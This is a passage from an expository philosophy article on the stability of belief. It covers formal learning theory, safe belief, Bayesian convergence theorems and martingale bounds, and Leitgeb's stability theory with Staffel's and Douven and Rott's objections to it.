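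On this approach, higher-ranked hypotheses are simpler, and an efficient method adopts a hypothesis only if it is the simplest one that fits the data. The encyclopedia gives an example from physics, Oliver Schulte's method for finding conservation laws, which chooses laws that rule out as many unobserved particle reactions as possible. For n known particles, the method revises its laws at most n times. On present data, its laws allow exactly the same reactions as physicists' conservation laws for charge, baryon number and similar quantities.

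According to the encyclopedia, counting mind changes gives a complete prescription for what to conjecture in the short run. But the encyclopedia also allows the ornithologist to have no opinion yet. The standard determines which answer she should give if she gives one, but not when she should give it, since she could generalise after one black raven or after a million without any extra mind changes.

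Some mind changes are worse than others. Genin and Kelly pay special attention to changes from a true hypothesis to a false one, and Hanti Lin also favours methods that never give up the truth after reaching it. Computable learners can't always meet this standard. In the problem of the printing machines, any computable learner that succeeds must, for some n, answer "every number" while "0 to s" is still possible. If the machine keeps repeating numbers from 0 to s, the learner has to switch to "0 to s". The machine may then print a larger number, which shows that "every number" was correct.

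### Beliefs that no truth would overturn

Some philosophers think a true belief must do more than eventually settle to count as knowledge. On the defeasibility account that Robert Stalnaker developed, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they would still believe it whatever truth they learned. Baltag and Smets call such a belief safe.

Suppose the traveller correctly believes that the 9:15 won't run today, but the railway's website lists it by mistake. If she learned only that the website lists it, she would conclude that the train was running. Her belief is true but not safe, because learning this fact would make her abandon it. She might still end up with this belief, since learning about the mistake would restore it. Learning in the limit allows such temporary changes of mind.

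A belief is safe if it is true in the actual world and in every world the believer ranks as at least as plausible as the actual one. Conditioning on a truth can eliminate any world except the actual one, so any of those worlds could become the most plausible one left. The traveller finds it more plausible that the website lists the train because it is running than that it lists the train by mistake. Her belief is false in a world that she ranks above the actual one, and learning certain true information would make that world the most plausible to her.

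In game theory, *Keep "hoping" for rationality* (Baltag, Smets and Zvesper, 2009) uses "stable belief" in a narrower sense, for a belief that survives the play of a game. The paper applies this notion to backward induction, in which players work out what a rational player would do at the last move, then at the move before it, and so on back to the first. Suppose that, by this reasoning, Ann should end the game at once, but she plays on. Bob has now seen her do something a rational player would not do, so it is unclear why he should still assume she is rational when he predicts her next move.

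Baltag, Smets and Zvesper answer that what counts as rational changes as the players learn more, so Bob can consistently believe that Ann is rational now even after learning that she was not. They show that players follow backward induction if they are rational and have common knowledge of a lasting belief in one another's rationality. (Common knowledge means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.)

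The table compares these notions with Dantas's.

| Notion | What may change | How long the belief must last | Must it be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dantas's stable belief | the reasoner's own thinking | from some stage onwards | no |
| belief learned in the limit | the data, item by item | from some stage onwards, in every possible world | yes |
| safe belief | any true information | without interruption | yes |
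| lasting belief in a game | the moves the players have made | throughout the play | no |

A belief can be stable without being safe. The reasoner that completes arithmetic from a bad list falsely believes forever that its axioms are contradictory, and no false belief is safe. Safety also doesn't guarantee that a belief would survive further thought, because these models treat believers as logically omniscient and so don't represent beliefs that someone would lose by thinking them over.

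### When data arrive faster than conclusions

A finite reasoner often receives new data before it has worked out what the old data imply. Kelly thinks that not knowing what the old data imply is much like not knowing what the new data will be. On his university web page, *Kevin Kelly*, he complains that Bayesian accounts treat not knowing whether the sun will rise tomorrow as excusable, but not knowing whether one's computer will halt as a fault. A computer that has shown only a blinking cursor for an hour may still produce an answer in the next second. Kelly (2003), in *Uncomputability*, therefore recommends treating uncomputable problems as learning theory treats empirical ones, as inquiries that can converge on the truth without any sign that they have done so.

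His work with Schulte combines the two kinds of inquiry. A simpler example than theirs is a theory about a series of signals. According to the theory, signal n will be 0 if An has no proof, and otherwise the number of the first proof of An in a fixed list that starts at 1. No algorithm can compute these predictions, since it would then decide which An are provable. Yet a computer can test the theory, eventually rejecting it if it is false and never rejecting it if it is true. When a signal is a positive number, the computer checks whether the proof with that number is the first proof of An, and rejects the theory if it isn't. When a signal is 0, the computer starts searching for a proof of An and rejects the theory if it finds one.

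This test can be very late. If signal 7 is 0 and A7 has only long proofs, the data have already refuted the theory, but the computer may not find a proof until a million signals later. Its backlog of searches may grow forever, but it will still find any proof that exists if it keeps giving each search more steps. If it dropped unfinished searches whenever a new signal arrived, it might never find a long proof.

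Kelly and Schulte show that a computable learner may be unable to succeed if it must reject a theory as soon as the data contradict it, a rule that seems reasonable and that Bayesian updating requires. Suppose a computer tested the theory about the signals, always rejected it as soon as the data contradicted it, and did not end up rejecting it for good if it was true. Anyone could then compute the theory's prediction for signal n by trying series of at least n signals on the computer until it failed to reject the theory. That series would have to match the theory's predictions, so the predictions would be computable, which they are not. An ideal reasoner loses nothing by following the rule, but a finite reasoner may need to keep holding a theory that its data already contradict.

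In Kelly and Schulte's own example, even a computer with unlimited time to think between observations could not always tell whether the data so far fit the theory. Each observation is a report on whether a statement of arithmetic is true, and the computer checks reports about complicated statements against reports about simpler ones. The simpler reports may not have arrived yet, so it sometimes has to wait for them. Kelly and Schulte suggest that this blurs the line between formal and empirical inquiry, though they also describe it more modestly, as the computer using an incomplete proof system that is good enough for the task.

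On either description, the example shows that Dantas's notion of stability differs from learning in the limit. Suppose a reasoner believes the theory until this test rejects it, and the data stop after contradicting the theory but before the reports that would reveal the contradiction arrive. The reasoner will keep the belief however long it thinks, so the belief is stable in Dantas's sense. If the data resume, the reasoner will eventually give the belief up.

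## How stable are the beliefs of an ideal Bayesian reasoner?

Further thought never changes an ideal reasoner's mind, so all its beliefs are stable in Dantas's sense. New evidence can still change them, but the standard theories limit how much. The limits depend on whether belief is all-or-nothing or comes in degrees.

### Keeping what the evidence does not contradict

In the standard theory of belief revision, evidence that is consistent with everything a person believes removes none of her beliefs, a condition called preservation. *The Logic of Belief Persistence* (Battigalli and Bonanno, 1997) analyses a slightly stronger condition, which requires her to believe exactly what follows from her old beliefs and the new evidence together whenever the two are consistent.

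They state this in terms of possible worlds. Let B be the set of worlds that the person considers possible today, and K the set that tomorrow's information leaves open. If B and K overlap, the worlds she considers possible tomorrow should be exactly those in the overlap. This condition combines two independent properties:

- No arbitrary expansion: she goes on considering every world in the overlap possible, so each new belief follows from her old beliefs and the information.
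- No arbitrary contraction: if there is an overlap, she considers no world outside B possible, so she keeps all her old beliefs.

Suppose the traveller believes that her train will run and that the station café is open, but has no opinion about whether it is raining. She then learns that it is. She expands her beliefs arbitrarily if she concludes from this that the café serves soup, and contracts them arbitrarily if she stops believing that the café is open.

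The condition requires her to keep her beliefs only when the information is consistent with all of them together. Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann had suggested in 1988 that a person should keep each belief until she knows that it is false. Battigalli and Bonanno show that this requirement is too strong. If the traveller learns that either the train is cancelled or the café is shut, but not which, she would have to keep both of her beliefs, because she doesn't know that either one is false. But together they contradict what she has just learned.

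Persistence can also be stated as a condition on her beliefs about her future beliefs. She should believe something today exactly when she believes today that she will believe it tomorrow. The ban on arbitrary expansion corresponds to the requirement that if she believes she will believe something tomorrow, she believes it today. The ban on arbitrary contraction corresponds to the converse. The proof assumes that whatever she learns is true.

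Persistence requires a reasoner to disbelieve in advance anything that would make her give up a belief. Suppose the traveller would stop believing that her train will run if she heard that a tree had fallen on the line. If she had no opinion about fallen trees, the news would be consistent with her beliefs and yet remove one of them, which persistence forbids. So she must already believe that no tree has fallen. She must also already disbelieve in strikes, floods, stolen cables and everything else that would change her mind. An ideal reasoner can have all these beliefs, but most travellers have never considered some of these possibilities, such as stolen cables.

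### How far a credence can move

An ideal Bayesian who learns E changes her credence in H to her earlier credence in H given E, which is P(H and E) divided by P(E). Epistemologists call this conditionalization. If she was already certain of H, she remains certain of it after learning anything she gave a positive probability. She also becomes certain of E and stays certain, so she never loses evidence. Thinking doesn't change her credences, because it gives her nothing new to conditionalize on.

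If belief means certainty, then, conditionalization guarantees persistence. If belief only requires a high credence, it does not, because evidence that she considered possible may lower the credence. (Hannes Leitgeb's notion of stably high credence adds a condition to prevent this.)

A credence below 1 can rise or fall, but an ideal Bayesian can't expect it to do either on average. Suppose the traveller is 95% sure that her train will run and is about to look at the departure board. She thinks there is a 10% chance of a warning, which would lower her credence to 50%, and a 90% chance of no warning, which would make her certain. Her expected new credence is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95, the same as her present credence. Probability theorists call a quantity with this property a martingale. A rise and a fall need not be equally likely. She is 90% sure that her credence will rise, but the possible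 fall is nine times as large.

In 1984, Bas van Fraassen proposed a related principle called Reflection. A person's credence in H today, conditional on her credence in H tomorrow being 70%, should be 70%, and the same holds for every other value. Averaging over the possible values gives the martingale property. Battigalli and Bonanno's condition on beliefs about tomorrow's beliefs is a counterpart for all-or-nothing beliefs.

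The martingale property limits the chance of a large fall. Suppose the traveller plans to stop collecting evidence as soon as her credence falls to 50% or lower, and otherwise on some fixed date. Her average credence when she stops must still be 0.95. Let q be the chance that a fall stops her. Her credence is then at most 0.5, and otherwise it is at most 1, so

0.95 ≤ 0.5q + 1 × (1 − q),

which gives q ≤ 0.1. The date can be as late as we like, so she should give at most a 10% chance to her credence ever falling to 50%. The example of the departure board reaches this limit exactly. In general, someone with credence p should give at most a chance of (1 − p) / (1 − c) to its ever falling to c. This is a case of what probability theorists call the maximal inequality.

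| Level to which the credence might fall | Greatest chance, starting at 95% | Greatest chance, starting at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 10% |
| 75% | 20% | 4% |
| 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 1.1% |
| 0% | 5% | 1% |

So 95% confidence is compatible with a good deal of wobbling near the top, but seldom with a collapse.

A second limit applies to the total movement of a credence. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) measure the uncertainty of a credence p as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at certainty. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in credence. For an ideal Bayesian, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

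To see why, suppose that her credence changes from p to p + d. Her new uncertainty is

(p + d)(1 − p − d) = p(1 − p) + d(1 − 2p) − d².

The average value of d is zero, so the middle term also averages to zero. Expected uncertainty therefore falls by the average of d², which is the expected movement. Adding up the steps gives the result for any longer period.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin. A person starts with a credence of 1/4 that both will land heads, so her uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, her credence drops to 0, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, her credence rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1, a movement of 1/16 + 4/16, or 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty.

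Uncertainty can't fall below zero, so the traveller's expected movement is at most 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. A single change of 10 percentage points adds 0.01, so she should expect, on average, fewer than five changes of that size or larger in her credence about this train, even if she could keep learning about it for ever. A gradual fall adds little movement. Going from 95% to 50% in one-point steps adds only 0.0045. The maximal inequality covers such falls because it applies however gradual they are.

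### Why she expects to settle down

These limits also explain why an ideal Bayesian doesn't expect to waver forever. If the traveller's credence falls from 95% to 50%, by the same reasoning it has at most a 53% chance of ever returning to 95%. From there it again has at most a 10% chance of falling to 50%. Each further round trip is at most one nineteenth as likely as the last, so the chance of infinitely many is zero. A similar calculation works for any other two levels, so with probability 1 her credence approaches some limit.

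Joseph Doob's convergence theorem, from the 1940s, identifies the limit of an ideal Bayesian reasoner's credence in a hypothesis H. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, state it for someone who observes an infinite series of zeros and ones. With probability 1, her credence in H approaches 1 if H is true and 0 if it is false. The theorem assumes that she conditionalizes on each observation and that the whole series would settle whether H is true. No series of tosses can show whether a coin was minted in Paris, for example, so the theorem doesn't apply to that hypothesis. It also assumes countable additivity, which means that if infinitely many hypotheses, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, exclude one another, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities.

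David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related theorem in 1962 about two people who see the same data. Suppose that Ann and Ben both conditionalize and have countably additive credences, and that Ben gives probability 0 to everything to which Ann does. Then Ben is certain that their opinions about the series will merge, meaning that the largest difference between their credences in any event in the series, including events in the distant future, will shrink towards zero. Without the assumption about zeros, their opinions may never merge. If Ann is certain that a coin is fair and Ben is certain that it favours heads by two to one, she will always predict heads with 50% confidence and he with 67%.

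Leonard Savage had already obtained a more limited result in 1954, which *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, 2018) describes. A finite group of investigators considers the same finite list of statistical hypotheses, and none of them starts out certain about any hypothesis. As they collect random samples, the probability that their credences are all concentrated on the true hypothesis approaches 1. Savage's argument does not need countable additivity.

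In Doob's theorem, "with probability 1" refers to the reasoner's own probabilities. Someone who starts out certain that a coin lands heads a third of the time is certain to be right in the limit, and she will never learn otherwise if the coin is fair. One might hope that only such dogmatists have anything to fear. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, reviews results by David Freedman from the 1960s that partly support this hope. If an experiment has finitely many possible outcomes and the reasoner gives some probability to every range of chances, however narrow, her credences will concentrate around the true chances, whatever they are. (More exactly, the true chances themselves give this a probability of 1.)

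Freedman showed that, when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, a reasoner can give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true hypothesis and still become ever more confident of a false one. Some starting credences lead to the truth whichever hypothesis is true, but they are rare in a mathematical sense.

### Certain of success at an impossible task

Belot thinks the convergence theorems are an embarrassment for Bayesians. He argues from problems like that of an ornithologist who sees infinitely many swans, each black or white, and asks whether only finitely many will be black. He requires only that her credence in "finitely many" eventually stay at 50% or above if it is true, and below 50% if it is false.

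Kelly and Schulte's demon can defeat any starting credences on this problem. Belot calls a reasoner open-minded if, whatever she has seen so far, seeing more swans could still move her credence either above or below 50%. The demon can move such a reasoner's credence back and forth across 50% forever.

The series that defeat an open-minded reasoner are also "typical" in a topological sense, which can be defined by a game. Two players take turns adding a finite number of swans to a series. A set of series is typical if the second player can ensure that the resulting series is in the set, whatever the first player does. The second player can defeat the ornithologist by adding enough swans on every turn to push her credence above 50% and then below it.

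One of Belot's constructions shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose she gives half her credence to the hypothesis that the colours are like tosses of a fair coin. She divides the other half among the series with finitely many black swans, listed with the all-white series first. The first gets nine tenths of this half, the second nine tenths of what remains, and so on. After ten white swans, she is more than 99% sure that only finitely many will be black. The demon can then bring her credence in this below 50% with five more swans, each chosen to rule out the most probable series left on the list. It can keep raising and lowering her credence in this way for ever, yet before she sees any swans, she is certain that such swings will eventually stop.

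Belot accepts that every other method fails on such problems too. He objects that a Bayesian must give her own failure probability zero. She can't adopt the starting credences she likes best and also think there is some chance that they will fail in the long run. Changing them doesn't help, since the new ones will fail on other series and will again give those failures probability zero. She also can't dismiss the failures as far-fetched sceptical scenarios in which the evidence never reveals the truth. Each swan rules out every series that disagrees with it, so the observations eventually refute every false series.

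Nielsen and Stewart read Belot as claiming only that rationality should permit some doubt about eventual success. This fits his text better than the reading of some critics, who take him to claim that it is irrational to give a typical set probability zero. That stronger claim would be hard to defend, because, as Nielsen and Stewart point out, it would make it irrational to treat a coin as fair. Someone who thinks a coin is fair is certain that the proportion of heads will approach one half, so she gives probability zero to the set of series in which it doesn't. That set is typical, because the second player can keep the proportion from settling by adding long runs of heads and then of tails.

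*Bayesian humility* (Elga, 2015) replies that Bayesians can permit such doubt if they don't insist on countable additivity. Bruno de Finetti had already rejected that requirement because of lotteries with one ticket for every whole number. If such a lottery is fair, no ticket can have a positive probability, since infinitely many equal positive probabilities would add up to more than 1. But if each ticket has probability zero, countable additivity implies that the probability that some ticket wins is also zero. Without countable additivity, a person can treat the lottery as fair. Elga shows that she can also give positive probability to failing on a problem like Belot's.

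This reply weakens the traveller's guarantee of stability. She can still show that her credence has at most a 10% chance of falling to 50% by any given date, but extending that bound from "by any given date" to "ever" requires countable additivity. Without it, she might give the fall at most a 10% chance of happening by each date and still be certain that it will happen eventually. Some Bayesians may prefer to give up modesty about the infinite future if it requires accepting this.

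Simon Huttegger replied in 2015 by considering large but finite numbers of observations instead of the infinite limit. Doob's theorem implies that the ornithologist can name a number of swans after which she is 99% sure that her credence will be within one percentage point of the truth (0% or 100%). This leaves room for doubt at every date she will reach. She can quantify this doubt using the identity between movement and uncertainty, because the movement she expects after a given date is at most the uncertainty she expects to have then. An ideal Bayesian is still certain about the limit, which is what Belot objects to, but she need not be arrogant about any forecast that could be tested in her lifetime.

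### What a finite reasoner lacks

The ideal reasoner's stability depends on abilities that no finite reasoner has, including logical omniscience. A person who is 95% sure of her answer to a long multiplication already departs from the Bayesian model, since an ideal reasoner would give the answer credence 0 or 1. If she checks her working and finds a mistake, her credence may collapse although she has learned nothing about the world outside her notebook. The limits on movement don't apply to such a collapse unless there is a way to treat the results of reasoning as evidence.

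The stability of an ideal Bayesian reasoner's beliefs also depends on perfect memory. Battigalli and Bonanno say that persistence has no motivation without it. Suppose a driver sees whether a railway signal is green or red and then forgets which it was. She now knows only that it was one or the other. That is consistent with what she believed before, so persistence requires her to go on believing "green" if it was green and "red" if it was red. But she can't tell the two cases apart, so she can't have different beliefs in them. Forgetting also breaks the martingale property. Someone who is certain today of what she had for lunch may reasonably expect to be much less sure next year, so her expected future credence is lower than her present one.

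The ideal reasoner also starts with a credence for every possibility that her evidence could bear on. A finite reasoner often thinks of a hypothesis only after seeing the evidence for it. She then has no earlier credence in the hypothesis to update by conditionalizing on that evidence, so she has to take some credence away from her old hypotheses and give it to the new one.

Augenblick and Rabin compared the benchmark with more than three thousand people's predictions about nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' credences moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. People whose credences moved too much on one event also tended to move too much on others, so the excess was probably not just chance. One possible cause is base-rate neglect, in which people give their earlier credence too little weight when new evidence arrives, as if they had forgotten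 some of the reasons for it. Simulated reasoners with this bias changed their minds more than ideal ones and ended up less certain.

But excess movement does not prove that someone updates badly. The identity describes what a reasoner should expect given her own probabilities, and an observer's averages will match it only if those probabilities fit the world. A perfect conditionalizer who started with mistaken beliefs about world politics could also move too much. Large random errors in reporting credences would have the same effect. Augenblick and Rabin found that movement and the fall in uncertainty were nearly equal in prices from the betting exchange Betfair once they removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

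## Is rational belief the same as confidence that stays high?

A person can give two propositions the same credence although new evidence would move one credence much more than the other. Suppose a gambler knows that one coin is fair. She knows nothing about a second coin, so she treats every possible chance of heads, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. For both coins, her credence that the next toss will land heads is 0.5. She then sees each coin land heads ten times in a row. Her credence stays at 0.5 for the fair coin but rises to 11/12 for the other. (With this starting point, h heads in n tosses give a credence of (h + 1)/(n + 2) in heads on the next toss.)

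The philosopher Brian Skyrms called this difference resilience. He measured it as 1 minus the largest change in credence that a specified type of information could cause. If the information is the results of ten earlier tosses, her credence about the fair coin has resilience 1. Her credence about the other coin has resilience 7/12, because ten heads or ten tails would move it by 5/12. The type has to be specified because seeing the next toss would move both credences to 0 or 1.

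Resilience is not enough for belief, since the gambler doesn't believe that the fair coin will land heads. A high credence may not be enough either, because evidence that she considered possible could make it fall sharply. In *The Stability of Belief*, Hannes Leitgeb therefore combines the two, arguing that a rational person believes a proposition if and only if her credence in it is stably high. He finds the idea in David Hume, following Louis Loeb's reading.

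### Making belief and credence fit together

Leitgeb starts from three assumptions about a rational person:

1. Her beliefs are consistent, and she believes everything that follows from them together.
2. Her credences obey the laws of probability.
3. There is some threshold above one half such that she believes exactly those propositions in which her credence reaches it.

The third assumption is called the Lockean thesis. Kyburg's lottery paradox shows that the assumptions conflict if the threshold is fixed in advance below 1. Suppose the threshold is 0.99 and a fair lottery has 100 tickets. The reasoner believes of each ticket that it will lose, so she must also believe that they will all lose, although she is certain that one will win.

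Raising the threshold to 1 removes the conflict but makes belief too demanding. In *Stable Beliefs and Conditional Probability Spaces*, Gkikas (2015) imagines a man, Aldo, who believes his friend Moritz will call. Aldo would still refuse a bet that wins him one drachma if Moritz calls and costs him 100,000 euros if he doesn't. With a credence of 1, he should accept it.

Leitgeb solves this by letting the threshold depend on the person's credences. Let X be the strongest proposition she believes, the one from which all her other beliefs follow. Leitgeb proved that, when there are finitely many possibilities, the three assumptions hold together exactly when X is stable. X is stable if her credence in it is above one half and would stay above one half after she learned anything consistent with X that she had given a nonzero probability. The threshold for belief is then her credence in X.

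A simple test for stability comes from considering the worst evidence she could get. X leaves some possibilities open and excludes the rest. The worst evidence rules out all the open possibilities except one, w, and none of the excluded ones. Her credence in X would then be

P(w) / (P(w) + P(not X)),

which is above one half exactly when P(w) is greater than P(not X). So X is stable exactly when every possibility it leaves open is more probable than all the excluded possibilities together.

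Suppose the traveller has lost her umbrella. Her credences are 0.60 that she left it at the office, 0.25 on the train, 0.10 in a café and 0.05 in a taxi. "It is at the office or on the train" passes the test, because the train is the less probable of the two and its 0.25 is still higher than the 0.15 for the café and the taxi together. If this is the strongest thing she believes, her threshold is 0.85.

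The test also shows why the theorem is true. Suppose that X leaves open a possibility w that is no more probable than all the excluded ones together. Then the proposition that w is not the case is at least as probable as X, because it leaves out w but includes all the possibilities that X excludes. By the third assumption, she believes it. But it doesn't follow from X, which leaves w open, so X was not the proposition from which all her beliefs follow. Conversely, suppose that X passes the test. Everything that follows from X is at least as probable as X. Anything that doesn't follow from X leaves out some open possibility, so it loses more probability than it could gain from all the excluded ones and is less probable than X. She therefore believes exactly those propositions that are at least as probable as X.

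Stability also guarantees preservation. If she learns something consistent with X, each remaining open possibility is still more probable than all the remaining excluded ones together, so she can keep all her beliefs.

The umbrella example has more than one stable proposition. "It is at the office" passes the test (0.60 against 0.40). So does "it is not in the taxi", because even the café, the least likely of the other places, has a probability of 0.10, against 0.05 for the taxi. In 2013, Leitgeb held that the strongest stable proposition fixes the threshold, as did Horacio Arló-Costa and Arthur Paul Pedersen in a similar theory. On that version, she has to believe the umbrella is at the office, though she is only 60% sure. Leitgeb later let the choice of stable proposition depend on context, including what is at stake and what she is paying attention to.

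The definition of stability can also use a threshold r higher than one half. If her credence in X must stay above r, each open possibility has to be more than r/(1 − r) times as probable as all the excluded ones together. Raising r can make a large difference, as in an example of Leitgeb's that Gkikas works through. It has eight possibilities, and the five most probable have probabilities 0.54, 0.342, 0.058, 0.03994 and 0.018. With r at one half, the first possibility is stable by itself. With r at three quarters, even the first two together narrowly fail, because 0.342 is less than three times 0.118, the total probability of the other six. The strongest stable proposition then leaves five possibilities open and has a probability of about 0.998.

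### Lotteries and buses

Under the theory, a person who treats each ticket in a fair 100-ticket lottery as a separate possibility cannot believe that any particular ticket will lose. If she ruled out ticket 1, each remaining ticket would have to be more likely to win than ticket 1, but they all have the same probability, 0.01. Ruling out more tickets would make this requirement harder to meet. She can believe only that some ticket will win. Pollock's principle of collective defeat leads to the same conclusion.

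If she asks only whether ticket 1 will win, the two possibilities have probabilities 0.01 and 0.99, and she may believe that it will lose. No paradox follows, because she can't combine this with similar beliefs about other tickets without distinguishing those tickets too. But what she may believe then depends on the question she is asking.

In *Beliefs, buses and lotteries*, Staffel (2015) argues that the theory still permits too much. Many philosophers think it is irrational to believe, before the draw, that a lottery ticket will lose, however many tickets there are. Someone who believed this would have no reason to keep her ticket. Lara Buchak has defended a broader constraint, that nobody should form a belief on purely statistical evidence. Suppose a bus hit your car at night. In one version, your only evidence is that the blue company runs 90% of the local buses. In another, the blue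 and red companies run half each, and a witness who is 90% reliable says the bus was blue. Your credence that it was blue should be 0.9 in both versions. Yet believing that it was blue seems rational only in the second, and courts likewise refuse to convict on statistics alone.

Staffel grants that Leitgeb can explain this pair of cases. The first resembles a lottery with 100 buses, in which each blue bus has a probability of 0.01 and the red ones have a combined probability of 0.10, so the belief fails the test. In the second, it is natural to distinguish only "blue" and "red", and 0.90 exceeds 0.10, so the belief passes. This explanation depends heavily on which distinctions are natural. If there are 50 blue buses and you wonder which one hit you, each has a probability of 0.018, and the belief based on the witness fails too.

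The explanation fails when the tickets have unequal chances. Staffel considers a lottery with six tickets, whose chances of winning are 50%, 30%, 11%, 5%, 3% and 1%. "Ticket 1 or ticket 2 will win" is stable, because ticket 2's 30% chance is greater than the combined 20% chance of the other four tickets. The owner of ticket 3 may therefore believe that it will lose, though it has an 11% chance of winning. In the fair lottery, nobody could believe that a ticket with a 1% chance of winning will lose.

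She gives a similar case about a football match. Exactly one of six spectators jumped the fence without paying. Each sat in a different section, and the proportions of fence-jumpers in the sections were 50%, 30% and so on, as in the lottery. She concludes that the theory allows you to believe that one of the first two people did it. Her case is stronger than she makes it, because knowing that exactly one of the six jumped changes the probabilities. If each person is a random member of their section, the probability for the first rises from 50% to about 61%, more than the other five combined. The theory therefore allows you to believe that the first person jumped the fence, even though the only evidence that singles them out is the section they sat in.

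A defender could say that Leitgeb's theory concerns a notion other than ordinary belief. Staffel replies that this would conflict with Leitgeb's own aims and leave it unclear why the other notion matters. A better defence uses Leitgeb's appeal to context. Someone thinking about a lottery realises that she would have exactly the same evidence if her ticket were the winner. Thinking about this possibility of error might raise the threshold to 1 in all lottery cases and all cases of bare statistics. A newspaper report that another ticket won is different, because she can expect that the newspaper would have reported something else if hers had won.

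Staffel's objection to this reply is that if stakes, interests and attention can rule out all the unwanted beliefs by themselves, the stability requirement is unnecessary.

The constraints are also open to question. Staffel mentions the proposition that not every golfer in a group will get a perfect score. Most people would believe this without hesitation, even though the evidence for it may be purely statistical. Bare statistics may therefore be a good enough basis for belief even if they are a bad basis for convicting someone. A philosopher who accepts this can keep the theory and treat the lottery and fence-jumper cases as surprising results.

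### The coin that has nothing to do with it

A harder problem for Leitgeb is that the permitted beliefs depend on how the person divides up the possibilities. Suppose the traveller remembers that she changed carriages halfway, and now distinguishes the front carriage from the rear one, with a credence of 0.125 in each. Her credence in "It is at the office or on the train" is still 0.85, but it now fails the test because each carriage is less probable than the excluded places, which have a total probability of 0.15.

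She can still believe that the umbrella is at the office or on the train, but only if she also holds the riskier belief that it is at the office. Otherwise she can believe only that it is not in the taxi. She has to believe either more or less than she did, even though thinking about carriages has given her no evidence about the café or the taxi.

The new distinction can be unrelated to the belief. In Staffel's example, someone's credence in p is 0.76, and the two possibilities in which p is true have probabilities 0.44 and 0.32. The other possibilities total 0.24, which is less than either, so she may believe p. She then considers how an unrelated fair coin will land, which splits each possibility into two equally probable ones. The p-possibilities now have probabilities 0.22, 0.22, 0.16 and 0.16. Since 0.16 is less than 0.24, she may no longer believe p. Branden Fitelson and Gerhard Schurz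 found the same problem independently.

The coin rules out more beliefs in the umbrella example, even without the carriages. It divides the office into two possibilities of 0.30 each, less than the 0.40 for the other places combined. The two train possibilities, at 0.125 each, are less than the 0.15 for the café and taxi combined. The two café possibilities, at 0.05 each, only equal the 0.05 for the taxi. No other combination passes either, so just considering the coin leaves the traveller able to believe only what she is certain of.

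According to Staffel, a theorem of Schurz's covers such cases in general. If the threshold is t and each possibility divides into n parts, the old beliefs can't all be permitted when n is at least t/(1 − t). This is because some part of an open possibility then has a probability of at most t/n, which is no greater than the 1 − t for everything excluded. With a threshold of 99%, 99 parts are enough. Seven coin tosses have 128 possible results, so considering them would rule out every belief that a person held with 99% credence or less.

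This undermines a more modest defence of Leitgeb, on which stability is necessary but not sufficient for belief and context decides the rest. The coin doesn't change the evidence for p or what is at stake if p is false, so if it was rational to believe p before, it still seems rational. A defender who denies this has to explain why ordinary believers don't give up their beliefs about umbrellas when someone tosses a coin.

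### How many possibilities does a person consider?

The examples so far have only a few possibilities. In *From Probabilities to Categorical Beliefs*, Douven and Rott consider what happens when there are more. They cite an estimate that a person eventually has about a million pieces of knowledge. If these were logically independent beliefs, there would be 2 to the power of a million combinations of truth values, a number with more than 300,000 digits. Evidence rules out many of these combinations, but surely leaves more than three or four.

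They measured how often each of three rules would let a person believe anything she was not certain of. The rules were the Lockean thesis, Leitgeb's rule, and one from Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly that excludes a possibility if it is much less probable than the most probable one. With a threshold of 0.9, "much less" means less than a ninth as probable. For each number of possibilities, a computer picked credences at random at least a million times, with every assignment equally likely. The table shows how often each rule allowed an uncertain belief at that threshold.

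| Number of possibilities | Lockean thesis | Lin and Kelly | Leitgeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 39% | 18% |
| 8 | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 12% |

For Leitgeb's rule, the figure levels off at about (1 − r)/r, which is about 11% when r is 0.9 and about 1% when r is 0.99. At 0.9, about 95% of the successes came from excluding only the least probable possibility. Douven and Rott conclude that the theory is hardly less sceptical than requiring certainty.

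They use the same numbers for the Lockean threshold and for the level above which credence must stay in Leitgeb's rule, but a defender can set the two separately. The traveller's threshold for belief was 0.85, although her credence in X only had to stay above one half. Douven and Rott found that when r, the level above which credence must stay, is one half, random credences practically always allow some uncertain belief.

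Even on the most lenient version of the rule, someone who leaves many possibilities open can believe only what is almost certain. If X leaves k possibilities open, each must be more probable than everything X excludes combined. X must then be more than k times as probable as its negation, so their credence in X must be greater than k/(k + 1). That threshold is two thirds with two open possibilities, 99.9% with a thousand, and 99.9999% with a million.

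The random credences are also open to objection, because people form beliefs after evidence has made some possibilities far less probable than others. Douven and Rott defend them by saying that no assignment is more likely than another in advance. If the possibilities can be listed so that each is less than half as probable as the one before it, then each is more probable than all the later ones combined. Such credences allow many uncertain beliefs. But irrelevant distinctions, such as how a coin lands, remove this advantage, because each toss splits every possibility into two equally probable ones.

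Leitgeb would reply that a person doesn't use the finest possible distinctions. He treats possibilities as cells of a partition, each grouping together cases the person isn't distinguishing in the context. If she is interested in only three propositions, she needs at most eight cells. Douven and Rott point out that even with eight cells, his rule is much stricter than its rivals, and that ordinary inquiries can need far more. They cite a study that predicted dementia from six risk factors with three levels each. Representing every combination, with and without dementia, takes 1,458 cells.

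They also object to letting beliefs vary so much with the context. People have firm convictions they are not thinking about, and those convictions still limit what they can rationally believe. Someone who contradicts what she said yesterday can't excuse herself by saying she was considering a different question then.

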